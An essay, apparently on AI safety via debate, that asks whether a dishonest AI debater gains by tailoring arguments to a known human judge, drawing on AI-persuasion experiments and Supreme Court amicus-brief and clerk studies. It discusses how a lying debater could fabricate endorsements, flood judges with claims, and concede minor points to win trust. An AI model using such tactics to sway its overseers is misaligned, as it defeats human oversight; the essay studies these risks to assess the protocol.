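An experiment that measures only accuracy gives only the sum of the three terms. The human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment were right in 88% of debates, so the sum was about 2. The debaters had little to tailor their arguments to, so *h* and *d* were probably small, and the result mostly reflects *t* for questions of that kind. It gives little indication of how large *d* would become if debaters trained for a long time on the same people's verdicts.

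Optimists assume that *h* and *d* stay close together, because both debaters are equally good at tailoring, and expect *t* to grow as debaters get better at finding real flaws. Pessimists assume that training raises *d* faster than *h*, while *t* can't grow beyond what the judge can check. In an obfuscated argument *t* may be close to zero, and then the judge is wrong more often than right even if *d* is only slightly larger than *h*. People who think that knowing the individual judge adds little expect both *h* and *d* to be small. They think most of the harm comes from tricks that work on almost everyone, which have already lowered *t*.

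### Whether lies are easier to tailor

Pessimists have reason to expect *d* to exceed *h*, because an honest Bob can use only true statements, while Alice can also use false ones. If the judge trusts famous doctors, Bob has to find one who has spoken against the drug, but Alice can make one up.

A rough calculation suggests how much this freedom helps Alice. Suppose arguments' appeal to this judge follows a bell curve, and false arguments are on average as appealing as true ones. The best of 10 arguments will then be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. If Bob has 10 true arguments and Alice has 100 of any kind, her best argument will be about one standard deviation more appealing than his. If each standard deviation shifts the judge's log-odds by 0.8, a judge who would otherwise be right 73% of the time will be right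 about 55% of the time. Increasing Alice's choices from 100 to 1,000 would help her less than increasing them from 10 to 100.

Bob's reward doesn't require him to be honest, so training could teach him to invent doctors too, which would bring *h* closer to *d*. But the judge would then be choosing between two sets of fabrications, and *t* would probably fall because the real evidence would influence her decision less.

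Carro and colleagues found a hint that false positions can persuade better than true ones even without tailoring. When similar judges discussed a question as a panel, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, so the advantage seems to have come from the mix of judges rather than from falsehood itself.

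Optimists reply that false claims leave more to attack. An invented endorsement has no record behind it, and it has to fit everything else Alice says. Once Bob exposes it, the judge may stop trusting her other claims. *d* should therefore include what Alice loses when Bob catches her, which could make it smaller than *h* or even negative. The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* states the assumption behind such hopes, that every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad. The same must hold for bad objections to good arguments, since otherwise a model could come up with clever objections to almost anything.

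Knowing the judge may also help the honest debater more than the liar when the judge's error is a simple misunderstanding. Irving and Askell held an informal debate about whether two classes of computational problems are probably equal. The lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar, and the honest debater never corrected the misunderstanding because the judge's thinking wasn't apparent. Information about what the judge believed would have helped the honest debater a lot, and probably would have done little for the liar, who was already winning. Irving and Askell let a judge ask questions throughout their next debate.

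The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* presents the tournament of Khan and colleagues as encouraging. In the model's terms, *t* + *h* rose faster than *d* as the debaters got better at winning. But those debaters had not trained on their judges' verdicts, so the result is weaker evidence about a debater that has learned over a long training run what one kind of judge overlooks.

The optimists' reply is also weaker when Alice panders without saying anything false, because Bob then has no lie to expose. For example, the cardiologist may really have endorsed the drug.

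## The case that knowing the individual judge adds little

A third group doubts that knowing her judge would help Alice much, though optimists and pessimists both assume it would help. This group accepts that AI can be very persuasive, but they think it persuades by quickly producing many relevant claims, and that the same claims work on most people. If they are right, Alice should use her 100 words to give more facts about the heart rather than to tailor one fact to a judge who trusts famous names.

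Most of the evidence comes from experiments without an opposing debater. These experiments mostly use political questions with no agreed right answer, so they can show whether tailoring sways people but not whether it misleads them.

### Personal information compared with other ways to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In it, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

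Only some models received information about the participant. In the simplest version, the model's instructions included her first rating and her written reasons for it. The researchers also fine-tuned models on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts, such as her party, her education and how sure she was of her opinion. They then trained a reward model on the same data. At each turn, it scored 12 or 20 candidate replies by how much they were likely to move her, and she saw the highest-scoring one.

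Averaged over the three methods, personal information added 0.43 percentage points to the shift in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point. Other changes to the models did more:

| Change | Added shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
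| A reward model that picks the replies of open-source models | 2.32 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |

The researchers also compared eight instructions on how to persuade. Two involved adapting to the listener: moral reframing, in which the model ties its position to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which it draws out the listener's views before arguing. Both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

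Hackenburg and colleagues attribute these results to the number of checkable claims a model makes. Instructions that produced more claims also produced larger shifts, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Across all the conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations may have caused part of the shifts.

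### Slowing the AI down

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later came closer to testing this explanation directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Across their experiments, they analysed 18,978 conversations in which 6,923 people talked with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament and elite competitive debaters, who could win bonuses of £1,000. AI moved opinions by 13.9 points on average, about six points more than the elite debaters did.

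The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The coached debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. In the same experiment, the researchers limited another group of AI persuaders to human speed and message length. These wrote about 55 words per message after a delay of about 92 seconds, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The restriction lowered the AI's result by 4.2 points, which put it level with the coached debaters.

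It also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. Listeners rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. They also felt less understood, but that drop was only about half as large.

People who adapted to their listener had no visible advantage. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the partner's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and perhaps they turned to stories and questions when the listener was hard to persuade. In another experiment, 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, trailed the AI by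 5.9 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues give three possible reasons why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, listeners may take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument to which this particular listener is receptive. The last explanation, if correct, would considerably weaken the third view. Alice could mention cholesterol, the cardiologist, a treatment guideline and a grateful patient, and win because one of the four suited the judge. Making more claims would then be a substitute for knowing the judge, and a debater who did know her could get the same result with one sentence.

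### Tailored political messages

Earlier experiments with single messages also found little benefit from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words on four political issues for 8,587 people in the United States. Some people got a generic message, some got one tailored to between one and nine facts about them, such as age, religion, occupation and party, and others got one tailored to false facts about them.

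The generic messages moved opinions by 6.2 points, the correctly tailored ones by 4.8 and the falsely tailored ones by 3.1. The difference between the generic and correctly tailored messages was not statistically significant, and tailoring to nine facts worked no better than tailoring to one. The falsely tailored messages did significantly worse than the generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for appeals to donate money. Falsely personalised appeals consistently raised less than generic ones, while correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other.

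A debater who guesses wrongly about its judge may therefore do worse than one who doesn't guess. For example, if Alice talks about hospital wards, she could lose the vote of a retired nurse who hated the job. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what different groups believe, or reduced each group to its most typical member. They describe their result as a probable lower bound, and both faults could shrink as models improve.

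Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, one on immigration and one on politics in the classroom. GPT-4 tried to move people away from their existing opinions with a generic message, a message tailored to their background and views, a six-turn conversation, or an interview about their own experiences and doubts. Most approaches moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. The tailored message did no better than the generic one, and the interview was often the least persuasive.

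The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they would have missed a gain of 0.43. The tailoring may also have been shallow. To check that the four approaches differed in presentation and not in the quality of their arguments, the researchers had a model summarise each message's main argument in a sentence. The summaries were much alike across the approaches. But a debater who tailors only the presentation would reword its argument about cholesterol, when this judge needed to hear about the cardiologist.

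### Evidence that knowing the listener helps

The best-known counter-evidence comes from an experiment that looks more like a debate. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people took part in 600 short debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. After the debate, participants again rated how much they agreed with the proposition.

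GPT-4 with these facts did best. The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the other side were 81% higher than after a debate with a human who had no personal information. This comparison changes both the kind of opponent and what it knew, so isolating the value of the facts requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them. The original article reported that difference as statistically significant (p = 0.04). In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrected a calculation error. In the corrected analysis, the facts raised the odds by an estimated 49%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% decrease to a 128% increase (p = 0.07).

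The corrected result doesn't establish that personal information helped. It also doesn't show that the effect was small, because an experiment with about 150 debates per type of opponent could have missed a sizeable one. Human opponents given the same information did no better than those without it, though they had no extra time to read it.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) provides clearer evidence for tailoring. The researchers asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned beforehand. For half the participants, it framed its arguments around their circumstances and values, without changing the recommendation, the evidence or the order of the conversation.

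With the tailored framing, the share of people who changed their ranking rose from 35% to 59%, and the odds of a larger move towards the AI's ranking doubled (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the AI's style to the participant's personality made no reliable difference. People noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but they didn't rate the AI as more correct or more trustworthy. A judge might likewise not hold tailoring against the debater who used it.

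All six rankings of the stocks were defensible, so the AI could sway these people but not mislead them. A person's circumstances are also a legitimate reason to prefer one stock, as when someone close to retirement chooses the safer one. But whether a drug prevents second heart attacks doesn't depend on the judge's age or values, so knowing them helps Alice less.

Earlier studies of personality had raised the worry. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for opposite personalities, such as one for outgoing people and one for reserved people. On three of the four traits tested, participants tended to favour the advertisement that matched their own personality. This largely held in a repeat with 471 people,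 even when the researchers told them that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities.

But these people chose between an advertisement written for someone like them and one written for their opposite, so their preference could come entirely from the mismatched advertisement putting them off, much as false tailoring did in the political experiments. They also judged which advertisement was more effective, which doesn't show that it changed their minds. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) likewise relied on how persuasive people found political advertisements matched to their personality.

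Teeny and Matz objected that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographic facts instead of rich psychological ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that party, race and age strongly shape political opinions, and that their experiment had measured changes in opinion. They agreed that richer information might still make tailoring work.

### Why the results differ

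| Experiment | What the AI knew | Setting | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, first study | Personality type | Choice between two advertisements | Preference for the matching one on three of four traits |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political facts | One message | No gain detected |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographic facts and political views | One message | No gain detected |
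| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | First opinion and reasons, in some versions also demographic and political facts | Conversation | 0.43 points |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Short debate against the participant | Odds up 49%, not significant |
| Rahman and colleagues | Demographic facts and values | Conversation about investments | Odds of a larger move doubled |

Better information alone doesn't explain why the results differ. Someone's age and party are a poor guide to what she finds convincing, so the null results with demographic facts are unsurprising. But the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used people's own reasons for their opinions and still found a gain of less than one point. The larger effect in the stock experiment may be due more to the kind of decision. Participants had probably never thought about those three companies, and there was no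 wrong way to rank them.

The comparison group matters at least as much. In a conversation, an AI without a profile can still adapt to what the person writes. If she says she worries about hospital waiting times, it can talk about them. The figure of 0.43 points therefore measures what personal information adds to a conversation that already reveals something about the person. It could be small even if adapting to her replies were very effective. Single-message experiments avoid this problem because the AI has no replies to adapt to, but the two large ones were also the ones without people's own reasons.

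GPT-4 wrote the political messages in 2023 and 2024, and later models may make better use of a profile. But the 2025 experiments included GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and the gain from personalisation stayed below one point in every study. Few other experiments could answer this question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that had explicitly used personalisation, and most of the studies it covered tested one-off messages.

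The simple model of the judge's accuracy shows roughly how far apart the estimates are. Suppose the judge would be right 73% of the time, and only the dishonest side knows anything about her. If a gain of 0.43 points moves her from 50% to 50.43% confidence, her accuracy falls by about a third of a percentage point. If knowing her instead raises the odds of a vote for the dishonest side by 49%, as in the corrected estimate by Salvi and colleagues, her accuracy falls to about 65%. Both conversions are crude, since agreeing with a political statement is different from giving a verdict, but they show that the third view depends heavily on which of these experiments a debate resembles.

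### A judge whom the debaters meet hundreds of times

The participants in these experiments were strangers to the AI, and each talked to it once or a few times. A developer might use the same judge for hundreds of debates and record every verdict. Those verdicts would be better evidence than a questionnaire because they would show what actually persuaded her. No experiment has given a persuader such a record. Hackenburg and colleagues say that repeated conversations and persuaders whom the listener already knows remain untested, and Argyle and colleagues make a similar reservation about repeated contact and hard-to-obtain background information. Lawyers who know a justice personally are a closer parallel.

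*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated contact by having 992 people talk to an AI about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One version of the AI remembered earlier conversations, another had the person's answers to a long questionnaire, and a third had no personal information. How competent people thought the AI was and how close they felt to it changed mainly because they kept using it, whichever version they had. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and responded to advice. But the AI was giving advice, not trying to win a debate, and it had no record of which arguments had worked.

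Even with a record, a debater would learn one judge's quirks slowly. Suppose Alice wins half her debates before this judge, and naming a doctor would raise that to 70%. A statistician would need about 190 verdicts, half of them from debates in which Alice named a doctor, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If naming a doctor raised her success rate to only 60%, it would take almost 800. But 10,000 verdicts, 200 from each of 50 judges, would be enough to detect a shared weakness that raised the success rate by only three percentage points.

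During training, a debater should therefore find weaknesses that many judges share long before it finds equally large ones specific to one judge. This is a good argument for the third view, and it doesn't depend on the experiments with strangers. The argument is weaker when a judge's quirks are so large that a few hundred verdicts could reveal them, or when the debater has learned from other judges how to read a new one from her first few comments.

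Debates also leave room for fewer arguments. Suppose there are twelve possible arguments for the drug and each judge is receptive to only one. A debater that can make all twelve doesn't need to know the judge. If it can make only three, it will include the right one a quarter of the time by picking at random, and every time if it knows which one she is receptive to. The human-length limits in the 2026 experiments imposed a similar constraint, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether personal information became more valuable under them. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. They suspect that any benefit from the personal facts came from the issues it chose to raise, since its style hardly changed.

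### What works on judges in general

If the third view is right, hiding the judge's identity from the debaters would do very little to protect her. The AI that moved opinions by 13.9 points had no profile of its listeners. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people considered a fictional scenario. Much like the judges in the hidden-story debates, they had no prior opinions or knowledge about it. An AI assistant was more likely than an expert to persuade them, even when it didn't personalise its advice.

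Persuasion by volume can do harm because it doesn't seem to depend on the claims being true. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Listeners were hardly more likely to say that their partner had made things up when a larger share of its claims was false (a correlation of 0.05). In the 2025 experiments, pushing a model to use more facts sometimes made it less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

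Being false didn't seem to make claims more persuasive. Explicitly telling one model to use made-up information led it to make more false claims but didn't shift opinion any further. So Alice's freedom to invent would help her mainly by ensuring that she always has something to say.

Equal word limits would stop Alice from writing more than Bob, but she could still make eight short assertions in the space he needs to explain why one of them is false. The effects of AI persuasion fade, from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 when the researchers asked the same people again five to ten months later. That offers some reassurance about public opinion but not about debate, where the judge gives her verdict straight away.

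## Do amicus briefs change judges' votes?

Lawyers at the US Supreme Court have a long record of each judge's verdicts, which AI persuaders have so far lacked. The nine justices serve for life and publish their votes, usually with reasons. Outsiders to a case can submit arguments in amicus briefs, and those who write them know a great deal about the justices. Each brief goes to all nine, so filers normally tailor it to the whole Court or to a group of justices, though some aim at a single one.

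### Who files the briefs and who reads them

The petitioner is the side that lost in the lower court and asks the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. The respondent is the side that won. Either may be supported by amicus briefs from the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government, or from states, unions, companies and campaign groups. *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court* (Kearney and Merrill, 2000) counted 531 briefs in the decade from 1946 and 4,907 in the decade from 1986, when 85% of argued cases had at least one. Well-organised interests file most often. In a study of business law described in ProMarket's *The Robust Impact of Judicial Lobbying on the Development of Business Law* (2024), the US Chamber of Commerce filed the most briefs, with 77 against 33 for the next group.

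Court judges disagree about how useful the briefs are. Justice Breyer said they help turn judges into "educated lay persons" on technical subjects. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, wrote after 16 years of reading them that most only repeat the arguments of the side they support. Supreme Court justices don't read them all. Lynch (2004) reported in *Best Friends?* that their law clerks skim most briefs and pick out the helpful ones, and that some clerks pay special attention to who filed them.

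### Three models of a justice

In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Court considered whether psychotherapists could refuse to testify in federal court about what patients had told them. Fourteen amicus briefs, mostly from therapists' and social workers' organisations, supported such a privilege, and none opposed it. The Court created the privilege, and Justice Scalia complained in dissent that no self-interested organisation is devoted to pursuing the truth in federal courts.

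Kearney and Merrill set out three models of how justices decide cases, each with a different prediction about the fourteen briefs. In the legal model, justices try to get the law right. A brief helps its side if it contains relevant arguments or facts that the parties left out, and thirteen more briefs that repeat it add nothing. In the attitudinal model, which most political scientists studying the Court then favoured, justices vote according to fixed political beliefs. They can tell which side they prefer from the question and the basic facts, so amicus briefs should make no difference.

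The interest-group model assumes that justices have no strong views on most questions but care about their own reputation or the Court's. They can learn what organised groups want by looking at the covers of the briefs. A side should therefore do better the more its briefs outnumber the other side's, regardless of how good the arguments in them are.

A judge in an AI debate could resemble any of these. If she follows the legal model, extra arguments mostly inform her. If she follows the attitudinal model, neither Alice nor Bob can persuade her.

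### Fifty years of cases

To test the models, Kearney and Merrill recorded the outcome and the number of briefs on each side in all 6,141 cases the Court heard from the 1946 term through the 1995 term. Petitioners won 60% of the cases in which nobody filed an amicus brief, probably because the justices tend to take cases they think the lower court got wrong. The researchers used this figure as their benchmark. They also tracked four frequent filers separately: the Solicitor General, the states, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the union federation AFL-CIO.

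The table shows how many percentage points the petitioner's chance of winning changed when each filer supported one side. A minus sign in the last column means a gain for the respondent.

| Filer | Filed for the petitioner | Filed for the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| All filers | +1 | −7 |
| Solicitor General | +17 | −26 |
| States | +5 | −9 |
| ACLU | +6 | −1 |
| AFL-CIO | +3 | −14 |

The Solicitor General stands out among the filers. In a regression that accounted for the others, its support for the petitioner roughly doubled the petitioner's odds of winning, and its support for the respondent nearly halved them.

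The data gave less support to the interest-group model. No other case had an imbalance as extreme as *Jaffee*, so the researchers looked at smaller ones. In cases without the Solicitor General, the success rate of petitioners with two briefs against none was 19 percentage points above the benchmark, and respondents with the same advantage gained 24 points. But with three or more briefs against none, the petitioners' gain fell to under nine points and the respondents' gain disappeared. Each of these groups contained only 40 to 61 cases. The effect of imbalance also lost statistical significance when the regression included all four frequent filers.

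In the studies of AI persuasion, by contrast, conversations with more claims moved people further. Perhaps the first two briefs usually contain whatever the parties missed. Kearney and Merrill thought a more likely explanation was that cases with many briefs are the famous political ones, in which justices have already made up their minds.

They cautiously interpreted their results as supporting the legal model most, partly because briefs helped respondents more than petitioners. The Court agrees to hear only about 4% of petitioners' cases, so a petitioner who gets that far usually has a skilled lawyer. The respondent may still have the lawyer who won in the lower court, who may have little Supreme Court experience. An outsider can then supply arguments that the respondent's lawyer overlooked, much as a third debater might remind Bob of the trial if he had forgotten it.

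The explanation is plausible, but the data don't test it directly. The researchers couldn't read all of the more than 12,000 briefs, so they used rough proxies for quality. Briefs from more experienced lawyers were associated with gains of eight to ten points, but in only 120 cases, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Briefs that the Court cited did no better than average. The ACLU and the AFL-CIO, both known for good briefs, each had a clear effect on only one side.

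### The argument or the name on the cover

Collins (2004), in *Friends of the Court*, found that amicus support increased a party's chance of winning. He tested whether briefs might work by showing the justices how many people a ruling would affect, or by strengthening a party's case with further information. The information explained the effect better than the number of groups involved.

If justices use the information in briefs, some of it should appear in their opinions. Collins, Corley and Hamner (2015), in *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on U.S. Supreme Court Opinion Content*, ran plagiarism-detection software on more than 2,000 briefs and the Court's majority opinions. They also read the passages around 1,032 matching phrases from a random sample of 60 briefs, to check that the justices weren't quoting briefs in order to reject them. Only seven of the phrases appeared in a criticism.

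How much language the justices borrowed from a brief depended mainly on the quality of its argument, how much it repeated other sources, its ideological position, and who had filed it. The researchers had expected repetition to help because people tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before. Any debater could exploit that general weakness. But repetition also makes borrowing harder to trace, since a phrase that appears in an amicus brief, a party's brief and the lower court's opinion could have come from any of them.

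In *Quality Over Quantity*, Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt (2013) argued that justices take into account how powerful the groups filing briefs are, as well as how many groups support each side. They measured a group's power by its position in the network of organisations that sign briefs together. They also found that the more conservative justices became less likely to vote for the liberal side when a powerful liberal group supported it.

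Justices may use a filer's usual politics to decide whether to trust a brief. In signalling theory, a listener who can't check a message considers what the sender stands to gain. The listener has reason to believe a sender who shares her goals or one who argues against its usual side. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), for example, the Court considered whether police could search someone because an anonymous caller had said he was carrying a gun. The ACLU opposed such searches, as expected. The National Rifle Association, a conservative group that seldom sides with the ACLU, also opposed them because it wanted to protect gun owners.

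Political scientists tested this theory on 9,851 votes by the eleven justices who served between the 1991 and 2002 terms. They classified each interest group as liberal or conservative from its website and stated aims, independently of the side it took in a case. On average, briefs from groups arguing for their usual side were not associated with the justices' votes. When five conservative groups signed briefs for the liberal side, the predicted chance of a liberal vote rose from about 45% to 55%.

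The association between briefs and votes depended on the justices' ideology. When conservative groups argued for a liberal outcome, only conservative justices were more likely to vote for it, and when liberal groups argued for a conservative outcome, only liberal justices were. When liberal groups argued for a liberal outcome, liberal justices seemed more likely to vote for it and conservative justices less likely.

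A justice could pick up such a signal from the cover without reading the brief, or use it to decide which briefs to read, and the votes would look the same either way. A common cause could also explain the pattern. The gun association joined *Florida v. J.L.* because the case affected gun owners, and a conservative justice who cared about gun rights might have noticed that without the brief. The researchers replied that if groups and justices were only reacting to the same facts, their positions should also match when groups argue for their usual side. But the unusual cases that lead a group to switch sides may also be the ones that lead a justice to switch.

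The studies disagree about which judges are easiest to sway. *Judges and Friends* (Collins and Martinek, 2015) found that amicus briefs in the federal appeals courts influenced moderate and conservative judges but not liberal ones. Black (2018) found that the amount of information mattered more in those courts than the type of group providing it.

### Choosing words to win votes

The studies of votes and imbalances take briefs as given and measure their effects. *The Utility of Text* (Sim, Routledge and Smith, 2014) also models how a filer decides what to write. Its data covered 2,074 cases from the 1990 to 2012 terms and 7,258 amicus briefs. Software sorted the language of the briefs into 30 topics, and the model estimated each justice's position on each topic from the justice's votes.

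Let θ be the share of each topic in the parties' own briefs, and Δ the share in the amicus brief. The filer chooses Δ to maximise

Σⱼ P(justice *j* votes for the filer's side, given Δ) − (ξ/2)‖Δ − θ‖².

The sum is the number of votes the filer can expect. The second term is a penalty for departing from the topics the parties wrote about, and ξ sets how fast that penalty grows. The best brief is tailored to the justices whose votes are in doubt. It spends more words on the topics they care about, but the penalty keeps it from straying too far from the case.

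Sim and colleagues then measured how well different models predicted which justices would vote together in cases the models had not seen. A model that used only the parties' briefs was correct for 67.1% of pairs of justices, and adding the topics of the amicus briefs raised this to 69.0%. A model that also assumed filers choose their topics to win votes reached 74.2%. Only this last model did better than guessing that every decision would be unanimous, which scored 71.4%.

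The improvement suggests that filers choose their words with the justices in mind, but it doesn't show that the words change votes. If a filer knows the justices well, its choice of topics reveals how it expects them to vote, and the model can use that information even if no justice reads the brief. Sim and colleagues also warn against drawing a causal conclusion.

They also tried the model on the case in which the Court upheld most of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. According to the model, an opponent of the law should have devoted about 70% of its brief to the requirement to buy insurance, and a supporter about 80% to Congress's power over interstate commerce. The model was least certain about Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kennedy, the two justices most worth persuading, and it predicted both votes wrongly.

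### Judges who face elections

Unlike US Supreme Court justices, many state supreme court judges have to win elections. In *Lobbying Justice(s)?*, Becker Kane (2017) analysed more than 14,000 votes by state supreme court judges in three areas of law. In complex areas, the results generally fitted the view that briefs work by providing information. In politically contentious areas, judges who faced competitive elections seemed to respond to briefs in a way more closely tied to their re-election and campaign fundraising.

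In her earlier dissertation, *Lobbying Justice*, Becker Kane (2015) studied over 2,300 decisions from 1995 to 2010 on product liability, the environment and free speech. Briefs from interest groups had the most influence in areas where those groups routinely donate large sums to judges' campaigns. This may be because a brief reminds a judge who could pay for her next campaign, or for her opponent's. An AI debater normally has nothing comparable to offer its judge, so this kind of influence shouldn't carry over to debate unless the judge stands to gain from one of the answers.

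### Why a winning record proves little

A filer can have a high success rate without changing any votes if it supports parties who were already likely to win. Suppose the Solicitor General supported only petitioners who already had a 77% chance of winning. Those petitioners would win 17 points more often than the benchmark, the same margin as between 1946 and 1995, even if the justices ignored its briefs. Kearney and Merrill note that picking likely winners can build a filer's credibility with the Court and make a group look effective to its members. A similar problem arises in state courts, where Becker Kane found that interest groups concentrate on elected courts and on states that share their politics.

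The Solicitor General's record as an amicus is stronger evidence of influence than most filers' records. The Court often asks the office to file, so the office doesn't always choose the case, though it still chooses the side. Earlier studies that Kearney and Merrill review found that the office backed the winner about three times in four, whether it argued for a liberal or a conservative result. Even so, the office is staffed with experts on the Court who should be good at predicting its decisions, so its success may partly reflect prediction.

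Briefs on opposite sides can cancel out and hide a real effect. If each side's briefs add ten percentage points to its chances, a petitioner who would win 60% of the time without any briefs still wins 60% of the time when both sides have them. This seems to happen often. In the 2,287 cases with at least two briefs supporting the parties, the most common difference between the number of briefs on each side was zero. Kearney and Merrill compare this to an arms race in which groups file because they fear their rivals will. In a 1989 abortion case, 46 briefs supported one side and 32 the other.

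In 1993, Songer and Sheehan avoided this cancelling out by comparing 132 pairs of similar cases. In each pair, interest groups had filed for only one side in one case and hadn't filed at all in the other. Parties with support won about as often as parties without it. Kearney and Merrill object that the matching was crude, since any two labour disputes could count as the same issue. The study also left out the Solicitor General, the most successful filer.

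Collins and colleagues accept that matching language between a brief and an opinion doesn't show that the brief influenced the decision. A justice may first decide how to vote and then take a well-written paragraph from a brief to save time. Justices may also prefer to borrow from briefs that match their existing views. Both possibilities would help explain why the briefs that the Court cited had no better record than the rest.

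A controlled test would withhold the briefs from randomly chosen justices, which no court is likely to allow. There is also no established set of correct rulings to check votes against, so even if a brief clearly changed a justice's vote, researchers couldn't tell whether it had misled her.

### What the objections leave standing

The evidence is strongest that amicus briefs affect what the Court writes. In *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961), the Court overruled its own precedent and barred state courts from using evidence illegally seized by police. Only the ACLU had asked for this, in an amicus brief, though the majority may already have wanted it. The wording of the Court's opinions also matters because lower courts have to follow them. *Constitutional Precedent of Amicus Briefs* (Huang and Roemheld, 2016) points out that an opinion creates law whether or not its facts are accurate, and that some groups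 openly file briefs to shape the law over time.

The evidence on votes is weaker. It probably rules out the strict attitudinal model, in which briefs never matter, because several studies with different methods have linked briefs to votes and the *Mapp* brief gave the Court an option it might not otherwise have considered. It doesn't establish how large the effect is. It also doesn't show that filers win by telling justices what they want to hear, since briefs from groups arguing for their usual side had no association with votes on average. This result mildly supports the view that tailoring adds little, but all nine justices received the same briefs, so these studies can't measure the effect of a brief written for one of them.

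A judge in an AI debate may also lack the cue that seems to help filers who argue against their usual side. When experimenters assign the answers, Alice has no usual side, so the judge learns nothing from Alice's defense of the drug. The judge could still give Alice credit for admitting a weakness in her case, as a justice might trust a group that breaks with its allies. But if such admissions win debates, training will reward them, and Alice could learn to concede small points to be believed on the one that matters.

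## Does advocacy aimed at one judge win that judge's vote?

A US Supreme Court justice usually has four law clerks, most of whom stay for a year. They summarise cases, prepare the justice for oral argument (the hearing at which the justices question each side's lawyer) and draft opinions. Many then go into private practice, and some later argue before the justice they worked for. Few writers of amicus briefs know any justice as well as a former clerk does, so if tailoring arguments to one judge works anywhere in the courts, it should work for former clerks.

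### Former clerks before their old justice

*The Influence of Personalized Knowledge at the Supreme Court* (Black and Owens, 2021) analysed justices' votes from the 1979 term to the 2018 term. Of 3,589 cases, Black and Owens kept the 62% in which exactly two lawyers argued, which makes it easier to isolate one lawyer's influence. They then paired each lawyer with each justice and recorded whether the justice voted for the lawyer's side.

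Thomas Saunders, for example, clerked for Justice Ginsburg in the 2007 term and argued a case before the Court in 2015. All nine justices heard the same argument: Ginsburg, six who had served with her during his clerkship, and two who had joined the Court since.

Former clerks differ from other lawyers in many ways, such as tending to work for better-resourced clients. Black and Owens used matching to account for these differences. They divided background variables into broad bands, grouped the pairs that fell into the same bands, and discarded any group without a counterpart for comparison. The variables included both lawyers' experience, the parties' resources, how well the lawyer's side fitted the justice's ideology, and whether the opposing lawyer had been a clerk. On a scale from 0 (alike) to 1 (nothing in common), matching reduced the difference between the comparison groups from 0.51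 to 0.10. They then ran a regression on the remaining pairs, with the same variables as controls.

| Lawyer's history with the justice | Estimated chance of winning the justice's vote |
|---|---|
| Never clerked at the Supreme Court | 57% |
| Clerked there before the justice joined | 57% |
| Clerked for one of the justice's colleagues | 59% |
| Clerked for the justice | 73% |

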